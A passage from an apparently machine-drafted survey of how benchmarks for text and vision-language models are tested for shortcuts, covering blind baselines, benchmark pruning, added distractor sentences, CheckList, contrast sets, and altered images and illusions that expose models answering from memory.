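|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The gains were largest on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions come from templates. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is 2. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them. Brown and colleagues also trained a simpler model, a random forest, to predict the sizes of objects in VSI-Bench. It relied almost entirely on the average size for each kind of object, which works well for dishwashers because nearly all of them are about 90 cm in their longest dimension.

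On MMMU, training did not help, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that success without the images comes mostly from what models learned before the test. That conclusion is less certain than it appears from the table, because counting right answers instead of averaging probabilities shows a gain of 5.4 points from training, and a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

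An ordinary blind test would have missed the patterns in VSI-Bench. On its multiple-choice questions, the untrained model scored 25.5, which is close to guessing and about the same as its score on MMStar. Training raised the model's score by 13.6 points on those questions but by only about 5 on MMStar.

Such patterns can raise the scores of real models, because developers often train on data made in the same way. Brown and colleagues trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions built from VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from learning typical answers.

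They then tried pruning the benchmark. Their automatic method deletes the questions with the highest s(x) in batches and recomputes the scores after each batch, because each deletion changes which of the remaining answers are predictable. They also hand-wrote filters for each question type, which deleted 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. To check that any effect came from which questions were deleted, they compared each method with deleting the same number of questions at random.

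The hand-written filters lowered the trained LLaVA-Video-7B's blind score from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with the video from 57.1 to 48.7, widening the gap from 12.4 to 16.7 points. At the same rate of deletion, the automatic method produced a gap of 14.1 to 14.7 points when it worked within each question type, while random deletion left the gap at about 12.4. On MMMU, where the test had found little to remove, pruning did no better than random deletion.

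Pruning made much less difference to most of the other models that Brown and colleagues tried. It widened the gap by more than 2.2 points for only two of seven, the two with the highest blind scores. The choice of questions to delete is also unstable, since the lists from the language model and the random forest had only 68 questions in common out of 1,132.

### Can a model use the image even if it doesn't have to?

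High blind accuracy means that a benchmark's questions can be answered without the image, but a model may still use the image when it has one. If a model's accuracy is F with the image and B without it, the image must have turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least F − B of the questions, which is 34% for GPT-6-Luna on HumanVQA. F − B doesn't measure whether the model also used the image on questions it got right both times.

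Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether language inference models ignore context when they have it. They compare the models to a student learning from examples with giveaway patterns. A student who sees only half of each example has to rely on the patterns, but one who sees whole examples may still learn the task properly. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on SNLI. It was right 70% of the time when it had only the hypothesis and 91% when it had both the premise and the hypothesis.

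They then picked examples that a simple model could get right from shallow cues, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One premise described a girl in a green field walking an ox, which contradicted the hypothesis that she was riding her ox in a desert. In the new version, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same label as before and be wrong.

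Without further training, the full RoBERTa was right on about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI examples and 75% to 76% of another 300 from a related task. It was evidently using the premise, although many of its training examples could be answered without it. But its accuracy was well below its usual 91%, and it fell to 42% on examples whose label had changed from neutral to entailment, so the patterns in the hypotheses probably still influenced it.

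In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of blind answering in the internal activations of two open vision-language models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it needed an image when it had none. They then paired rephrasings of the same question about the same image whose responses had received different labels, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the activations when the image was present.

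On VQA-RAD questions, the probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, they were right 65% and 68% of the time for Ovis and about 57% for Qwen. A classifier that used only the words of the responses generally did worse. Probes that used the change in activations when the image was added reached 97% in the best case, but this is less impressive because the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

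Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of blind answering. The model either answers from the text and ignores the image, or forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. Part of their evidence is that the wording of MMMU-Pro questions made Ovis more confident in the right answer, while the wording of VQA-RAD questions made it less confident, even though it often answered those blind too. If they are right, removing giveaway wording from datasets would reduce only the first kind. They call this a hypothesis, and their labels are a weak basis for it because a model that reads an X-ray correctly may still give the same answer it would have guessed.

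### Shortcuts that a partial-input test misses

Low blind accuracy does not prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding code words to SNLI, one to each premise and one to each hypothesis. Together, the two code words determine the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
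| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with each of the three labels, so one code word alone doesn't help predict the label. In a version of the dataset that contains only the code words, a model that gets just the premise or just the hypothesis can do no better than guess. The dataset would therefore pass both partial-input tests, even though a model that gets both the premise and the hypothesis can score 100% without understanding a sentence.

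SNLI itself contains weaker shortcuts of this kind. Feng and colleagues gave BERT each hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the whole premise. For example, BERT correctly chose "contradiction" when given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera". Children who look at a camera in SNLI's captions are usually smiling, although a camera doesn't imply that a boy isn't crying.

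A shortcut can also lie entirely within the image. The X-ray model that recognised hospitals, for example, relied on a metal token in the scan. It would have failed without the scans, so removing them would have made the task seem to require reading X-rays. A tester would have to keep the scan and change the token to expose the shortcut.

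## What do tests with changed questions and passages reveal about text models?

Removing the passage shows whether a model could answer without it. To learn how a model uses a passage when it has one, researchers change the passage or the question and compare the new answer with the one they expect. Some changes, such as a typo or an added irrelevant sentence, should not affect the answer, while others, such as replacing "shortest" with "longest", should change it. Three influential designs date from 2017 to 2020, and more recent tests of language models use similar ones.

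### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of SQuAD passages that resembled the question but did not answer it. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else, by replacing words with antonyms and names or numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
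2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers correct the sentence separately, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

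AddSent then tries the remaining versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

Jia and Liang tested 16 published models on 1,000 SQuAD questions after adding a sentence to each passage. Average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%, and no model scored above 47%. They had not used twelve of the models while developing the method. For the four models they studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence.

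Part of the fall comes from choosing the worst version for each model. On AddOneSent, a variant that picks a version at random, the models averaged 46.6%, a fall of almost 29 points. People's F1 fell by only 3.4 points on the same variant, from 92.6% to 89.2%, so the added sentences were not very confusing in themselves.

Jia and Liang call the fault overstability, even though the models changed answers they should have kept, because the models missed a change of wording that altered the meaning. They treated a statement about NBC as if it were about ABC. The models did better when the question repeated a phrase from the passage. Mudrakarta and colleagues later used attributions to predict which added sentences would mislead the models.

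Training on similar examples did not solve the problem. The BiDAF model scored 70.4% on AddSent after such training, compared with 34.8% without it. But when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2%. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

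### Behavioural test suites

Software engineers often test a program by checking its output for chosen inputs, without looking at the code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this practice to language models with CheckList, a method and a software tool. Users go through a list of abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events, and write up to three kinds of test for each:

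- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. Given the passage "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and the question "Who is not an actor?", a BERT model trained on SQuAD answered "Mark". It failed every example of this type.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters in a question, so that "duty" became "udty", for example, the same model changed its answer 11.6% of the time.
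- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. In the Quora Question Pairs dataset, a model has to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. If "Donald Trump" becomes "John Green" in only one of them, they no longer do. BERT failed this test 35.1% of the time and RoBERTa 30.1%.

Invariance tests detect oversensitivity, and directional tests can detect overstability. Both compare a model's answers before and after a change, so they also work on questions without an answer key.

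These models had scored very well on held-out data. The SQuAD model had an F1 of 93.2%, and the two Quora models were about 91% accurate, which is better than people on that dataset. Sorting the held-out examples by category would not necessarily have exposed the problems. A BERT model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative was right on 91.5% of the held-out sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of simple test sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." RoBERTa failed only 7.2% of them, so the sentences were not unreasonably hard.

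Tests built from templates can also vary one detail at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the SQuAD model passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model chose the wrong person 89.1% of the time when the woman was the doctor, but only 3.2% of the time when the man was. With "secretary" instead of "doctor", the error rate was 4.0% when the woman was the secretary and 60.5% when the man was. All four versions had the same grammar, so trouble with negation cannot explain the differences. The model was evidently relying on gender stereotypes.

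To see whether CheckList helps people find faults, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 participants with at least intermediate experience in natural language processing. Each had two hours, including instructions, to test a BERT model trained on Quora Question Pairs. One group had no guidance, another had the list of abilities, and a third had both the list and tools for writing templates.

| Group (six people each) | Tests written | Examples per test | Serious bugs found |
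|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

The figures are averages per person, and a serious bug is a failure that the participant rated at least 3 on a five-point scale. Most of the benefit came from the list; the templates added less than one bug per person. The groups with the list also wrote more tests, which accounts for part of their advantage. The share of tests that revealed a serious bug was 38% without guidance, 54% with the list and 46% with both the list and the templates. The groups were small, but when another person rated the bugs afterwards, the results were nearly identical.

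Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model. The team had already tested the model extensively but found many new bugs with about 20 CheckList tests. There was no comparison group, so the team might have found some of those bugs in any five-hour testing session.

### Contrast sets

A contrast set consists of a test example and one or more slightly altered versions, usually with different right answers. A set with only one altered version is called a contrast pair. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts write contrast sets for ten datasets, which in most cases the experts had created themselves.

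The researchers listed the abilities that each dataset was meant to test, then edited examples from its test set by hand. For instance, in DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, they changed "shortest" to "longest" or swapped the dates of two events. They worked without seeing a model's answers, to avoid targeting the quirks of one model. Most edits took one to three minutes. At that rate, editing 1,000 examples would take about 17 to 50 hours.

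Small edits leave any giveaway words in place, so a model that relies on them tends to repeat its old answer. Gardner and colleagues measure this with consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every example right, including the original. Suppose each set is a pair of yes/no questions with opposite answers. A model that ignores the edit gives both questions the same answer, so it gets half of them right but has a consistency of zero. Random guessing would also get half right, with a consistency of 25%.

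Gardner and colleagues tested models that were among the best of the time:

| Dataset | Original test set | Altered examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Quoref (what names and pronouns refer to) | 70.5% | 55.4% | 29.9% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |

The first two columns of scores are F1 for DROP and Quoref and accuracy for the others. Consistency is lower than accuracy partly because a model has to be right on every example in a set. On IMDb, where each set is a pair, independent errors would give a consistency of 0.938 × 0.842, or about 79%. The actual figure is 77.8%, so it adds little information beyond the two accuracies.

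Low scores on contrast sets are also more informative than high ones. Gardner and colleagues point out that experts can't write every variation of an example, so a model that passes may still fail on one they didn't think of.

### When a changed example is simply harder

A model might do worse on altered examples because they are harder or less clearly written, in which case people should do worse too. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four datasets by themselves answering at least 100 original questions and their altered versions, and none of them answered examples they had written.

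On IMDb, people lost 0.4 points and the model lost 9.6, so added difficulty explains almost none of the model's fall. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so added difficulty might explain nearly half of the fall. The other two datasets were closer to IMDb. DROP, where the model's score fell the most, was not one of these four datasets.

Another control is to make a second, milder change to the same question. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) describes 279 problems from the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, each with a simple alteration and a hard one. Every model did worse on the hard version. The simple version helps to separate trouble with unfamiliar details from trouble with a more fundamental change. But the hard version may also require more difficult mathematics, so the kinds of errors matter too. In many cases, models applied a memorised technique without checking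 that it still suited the problem.

Tests that add irrelevant passages have a similar problem, because the passages also make the input longer. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) separates the two effects by varying the share of hard distractors while keeping the length fixed. When all the distractors were easy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 89.0% of the questions correctly with 4,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and 87.0% with 128,000. At the longer length, its accuracy fell to 72.5% when a tenth of the distractors were hard and to 62.0% when all of them were. Length alone lowered this small model's accuracy only slightly, and making a tenth of the distractors hard caused more than half of the drop seen when all of them were hard.

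### Old failures cited as new ones

These controls show whether a failure was real for the model tested, but later models may not share it. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if they described new ones, and uses AddSent as the main example. Of the models Jia and Liang tested, the one with the highest ordinary SQuAD score had an F1 of 39% on AddSent. BERT-Base reached 64% in 2018 and XLNet-Base 69% in 2019, but papers kept citing the 2017 results as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

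Newer analyses were often out of date as well. Bowman randomly picked ten papers analysing pretrained language models from a 2021 conference. None included a model released after the summer of 2019, and half studied only BERT. Bowman thinks this is harmful because people who see a system working well will stop trusting researchers who call it incapable, and may then ignore accurate warnings about bias or other dangers.

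Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The last point matters because a model that makes any mistakes will score zero on a test made up only of those mistakes. AddSent is a milder case because it picks the most damaging of up to five sentences for each model.

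Later results partly support Bowman. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) reran the older tests on newer models with up to 13 billion parameters. The best AddSent score was 84.1%, only 9.7 points below the same model's score on ordinary SQuAD questions. But CheckList still exposed serious faults in the 19 models trained on Quora Question Pairs. All were more than 89% accurate on held-out questions, yet none scored above 95% on even half of the tests. On contrast sets, Flan-T5-11B was much more consistent than the 2020 models on some datasets, including Quoref, but not on BoolQ or DROP.

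The delay that Bowman described has continued. According to *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), the median age of the models in comparative evaluations published in 2026 was 531 days, and 68.7% of the evaluations used models at least a year old. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) estimate that 52.5% of abstracts in a large set of such papers state their conclusions about "AI" in general. They caution that they do not know whether any particular result would change with a newer model. An older model's failure is a reason to rerun the test on a newer model, which might pass or fail.

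### Reworded questions, new options and altered facts

Several studies from 2025 applied the older designs to more capable language models. Rewording a question tests invariance, because the answer should stay the same. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to reword each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times. Scores fell significantly across 34 models, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable.

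*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that rewording science questions lowered the scores of two models with about 7 billion parameters by between 6 and 10 points. Equally small models did the rewording, and some of the drop may come from questions whose meaning they changed by mistake. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models are usually more consistent but still answer some rewordings differently.

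*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) covers a much wider range of changes. It used 36 rules for whether and how a model's output should change when its input changes, much like CheckList's invariance and directional tests. Outputs broke the rules in 18% of cases on average. GPT-4 (2023) had the lowest failure rate, at 14%.

Changing the answer options has a larger effect. *None of the Others* (2025) replaces the right option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5% of its original value, depending on the model, and GPT-3.5-Turbo lost more than 85%. The new questions may be harder, since a model has to reject every other option instead of recognising the right one. But some models did worse than random guessing, which difficulty alone should not cause. Those models had probably learned that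 "none of the others" is rarely the right answer.

Some of the largest drops in score came from changing a fact in a familiar problem. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), small changes to the conditions of school-level problems often reduced the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high by more than 60%. Both models reason at length before answering, but this did not seem to help. According to the paper, the models may be reciting the solution to the original problem or mistaking the changed condition for a typo.

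*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) compares models with people on a similar test, made up of 149 variations on 25 well-known logic puzzles. Eleven leading models solved the original puzzles almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the variations, often repeating the solution to the original puzzle. Contrast sets revealed the same fault in 2020, in models that were far worse at reasoning.

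All of these studies predate the models released in 2026, which reason much better. The studies show that the failures persisted after the small models of 2020, but the drops in performance they measured are a poor guide to how much the best current models would drop.

### Irrelevant text and newer models

Distracting text was still a problem for GPT-4. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) found that its F1 fell by 14 points when the input included four extra paragraphs that pointed towards a plausible wrong answer. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a test that pairs factual questions with related documents that don't contain the answer. The model scored 30–40% lower with these documents than with none. Training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. As with BiDAF, a test with a different kind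 of distractor would show how far that improvement extends.

Text unrelated to the question now has little effect on most models' average scores. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. Made-up words are much easier to ignore than AddSent's sentences, which resemble the question, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would also ignore AddSent's sentences.

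The steady averages also conceal changes in the answers to individual questions. For question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy over repeated attempts with the irrelevant text, minus its accuracy without it. Zhang and colleagues define instability as the average size of these changes, ignoring their direction:

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|.

If accuracy rises from 50% to 100% on one question and falls from 100% to 50% on another, the average change is zero but the instability is 50 points. They also calculate the average drop in accuracy on the 10% of questions where it fell the most.

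Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. With 20 attempts in each condition, as in this experiment, its two scores would differ by about 13 points on average through chance alone. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect by resampling the answers given without the extra text, and subtracted it. The corrected results on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, were:

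| Model | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

On MMLU-Pro, most of the questions GPT-5.4 did worse on involved new calculation errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, nearly all the changes involved false facts. Random web pages and earlier, unrelated questions also made its answers unstable, so the effect is not limited to made-up words.

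These results come from models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable, and telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its loss on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 to 6.4 points. But raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce that loss further for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. With high effort, GPT-5.4 made few new calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

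A developer can't easily predict which questions will be affected. Changes in accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions were uncorrelated between models, and the questions with the largest drops in one model seldom had the largest drops in another. Accuracy was no more likely to change on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. It was somewhat more likely to change on questions where a model's answers already varied without the extra text, but this variation didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

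## What do tests with changed images and wording reveal about vision-language models?

A contrast pair for a vision-language model usually keeps the question fixed and changes the image so that the right answer changes too. For example, "Is the umbrella open?" might be asked about a photo of an open umbrella and a photo of a closed one. A model that ignores the image and always answers the same question the same way can't get both right.

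### Scoring pairs instead of single questions

Pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which both answers are right, works like consistency on contrast sets for text. On yes/no questions, a model that always gives the same answer to both items in a pair scores zero, and random guessing scores 25% on average.

Some models vary their answers from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model ignores the image and gives the first image's right answer with probability p and the second's with probability q. Its chance of getting both right is pq. Since p + q is at most 1, pq is at most 1/4, even if the question has many possible answers. A pair accuracy well above 25% is therefore good evidence that the image affects the model's answers.

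Pair accuracy also separates models more clearly. A model that reads the images correctly in half of the yes/no pairs, and gives the same answer twice in the rest, gets 75% of the individual questions right but only 50% of the pairs.

Other designs combine two images with two questions or two captions:

| Design | What has to be right | Random guessing | Same answer whatever the image |
|---|---|---|---|
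| One yes/no question, one image | The answer | 50% | 50% if the answers are balanced |
| One yes/no question, two images | Both answers | 25% | 0% |
| Two yes/no questions, two images | All four answers | 6.25% | 0% |
| Two captions, two images | Both matching combinations score above both mismatched ones | 16.7% | 0% |

In the last design, the model scores how well each of two captions fits each of two images. If it scores the four combinations at random, the two matching ones have a one-in-six chance of ranking highest, because there are six possible top pairs.

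### From VQA v2 to NaturalBench

In 2017, Yash Goyal and colleagues released VQA v2, an extension of the VQA dataset. For each question, they asked workers to find a similar image with a different answer. This made guessing common answers less reliable, although the standard score still counted each answer separately.

VQA-CP, released in 2018, redivides the VQA data so that the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. For instance, if "tennis" were the answer to most sports questions in training, a model that had learned to give that answer would do badly on the test.

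Winoground (2022) tests whether models can match two captions to two images when both captions contain the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The models of the time did little better than chance. ARO (2023) is much larger because its wrong captions are automatic rearrangements of true ones. But it shows only one image at a time, so a model may be able to pick the true caption from the wording alone. NaturalBench (2024) uses pairs of ordinary photographs with two questions per pair, and the answer to each question differs between the two photographs.

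### Altered pictures of familiar things

Image generators have made it much easier to produce image pairs that contradict what a model has learned. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to game boards, then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count these features. The models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones.

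Poor counting alone does not explain the low scores, because 75.7% of the answers matched the usual fact, such as three stripes for Adidas, and ordinary miscounting would not produce the same wrong number so regularly. The perfect scores on the unaltered images show that the models recognised the subjects, but the models could have got those scores without counting, because the usual number was also the right answer.

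Later models' scores on this test vary widely. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, reports 77.4% for its own Seed2.0 Pro, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The best score in the original study was 20.25%. The test images are public, so some of the improvement could come from training on similar pictures.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) used a more recent image generator to build 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images. Most of the counts were small, as in a picture of a rabbit with four ears. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on four-option multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images (96.9%) but got only 47.5% on altered ones, well below the much smaller Gemma-4-31B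 (64.6%).

Most of the errors again followed a pattern, with the models giving the usual number for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number for 11.4%. They were much more likely to miss a removed part than an added one, and tended, for example, to count a leg that an animal had lost. Some of the drop was probably ordinary difficulty with counting, since accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

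Majority votes among 25 people per image scored 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the altered ones. If each person were right only 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. The result shows that the images have clear answers, but an individual might do considerably worse than 97.5%.

Alzahrani and colleagues also tried several ways to improve the models' accuracy on altered images. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some images had been edited. The models normally ran with reasoning off, and turning it on for four of them added only 3.8 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 were not among those four and might gain more.

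The wording of the question can make such a test harder. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary images to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7% to 46.6%. But the main prompts mentioned the usual fact before asking about the image, so the scores partly measure how well a model resists a misleading hint that a user would not normally give. Adding cropped or enlarged views of the relevant part of the image helped these two models but did little for several open models, and sometimes made them worse.

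### Inverted illusions

Optical illusions pose a similar problem, because a model may give the right answer without measuring anything. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two identical circles seem to differ in size because larger circles surround one and smaller circles surround the other. A model may answer that they are the same size only because it has recognised a famous picture.

Sun, Li and colleagues tested this in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (CVPR 2026) with a set of images called VI-Probe. They altered each of 27 classic illusions at ten strengths so that the usual answer became wrong, for example by making the two Ebbinghaus circles actually differ in size. Control images kept the shapes to be compared but left out the misleading surroundings. The researchers asked two opposite questions about each image, such as whether the circles were the same size and whether they were different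 sizes, and gave credit only if both answers were right.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both average 48.1% on the illusions, but GPT-5 gave the textbook answer almost every time, a clear case of overstability. GPT-5 can have been right on both the original and the altered version in at most 4.5% of cases, while Haiku could have been right on both in up to 45.5%.

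The controls show how much of the failure comes from the illusion. GPT-5 was right on only about half of the altered controls, so many of the comparisons were hard for it even without the misleading surroundings. Adding the surroundings cost it another 48 points. R summarises this by dividing the change in accuracy between original and altered illusions by the corresponding change for the controls, ignoring the sign of each:

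R = |91.72 − 4.45| / |96.55 − 52.24| = 87.27 / 44.31 ≈ 1.97 for GPT-5.

An R above 1 means the alteration made more difference when the illusion was present, which the researchers take as a sign that the model is relying on memory. A low R is ambiguous because a model can get one by doing about equally well on both versions of the illusions, as Haiku did, or by doing badly on both, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B did.

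The effect of alteration strength is also hard to interpret. GPT-5's accuracy on altered controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations grew stronger, even though stronger alterations should be easier to see. Its accuracy on altered illusions was 5% or less at every strength, including strengths at which people reliably noticed the change.

In another experiment, the researchers told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. On the size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on altered images but fell by 84 points on the originals. They conclude that GPT-5 can detect the differences once it stops relying on memory. But simply switching its answers from "same" to "different" would produce much the same result, and the fall on the originals suggests that GPT-5 did something close to this.

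### New wording for the same image

Researchers can also keep the image and change the question. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. One was a harder version of the original question, two built on simpler sub-questions, and the last was written from the image alone. The table gives accuracy for four of the 11 models tested.

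| Model | Original question | Harder version | Written from the image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 46.1% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 45.7% | 42.0% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |

Every model did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Singla and colleagues treat the drops as a first sign that models rely on clues in the wording, which the new questions mostly remove. They then tested six of the smaller open models without the images. On the original questions, these models scored 40–69% with the image and 5–9% without it.

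This control is good evidence that the six models needed the images, but it weakens the case that clues in the wording explain the drops. If a model could answer hardly any of the original questions from the text alone, it had little text-only accuracy to lose when the wording changed. The new questions may instead be harder. An AI rater gave the original questions an average difficulty of 2.5 out of 5 and those written from the image alone 4.07. Human reviewers also had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied for the questions written from the image alone, compared with 21.9% for the harder versions of the original questions.

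The blind scores here are far lower than frontier models' blind scores on many multiple-choice benchmarks. The models here are smaller, and the questions may also be harder to guess. Larger models have learned more facts, so they might answer more of the original questions blind.

Wording inserted into a model's reasoning can also mislead it. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) added one sentence to the start of ten open models' reasoning, such as a false statement about the colour of a cap in the photograph. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly both without an added sentence and with a true one. On everyday photographs, the models were right 94% of the time after a neutral sentence about examining the image, but only 50% after a false one. Most of the other answers repeated the false claim.

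The researchers then replaced each photograph with a written description that included the relevant fact. Accuracy after a false sentence rose to 86%, so the models were much better at checking the claim against text than against an image. Models differed widely on the photographs, with Gemma-4-26B answering 84% correctly despite the false sentence and ERNIE-4.5-VL only 16%. The tested models did not produce the false sentences themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they make such mistakes in their own reasoning.

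When an image does not contain the answer to a question, the model should say so. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found that whether models do this depends heavily on the prompt. Three commercial models declined only 16.3% of unanswerable questions when simply asked to answer them. When asked whether each question could be answered from the image, they correctly said no for 94.9% of the unanswerable ones, but they also became too cautious and accepted only 68.4% of the answerable ones, down from 98%.

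### Exact answers about 3D objects

In October 2026, researchers reported tests of 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks. This is the 3D reasoning study in which some models kept part of their scores without the images. Models did worst relative to people when they saw an object from two opposite sides and had to count the blocks of each colour. The best model got every count right for 7.2% of the objects, compared with 93.3% for people, though the human figure comes from 30 volunteers who each answered one example.

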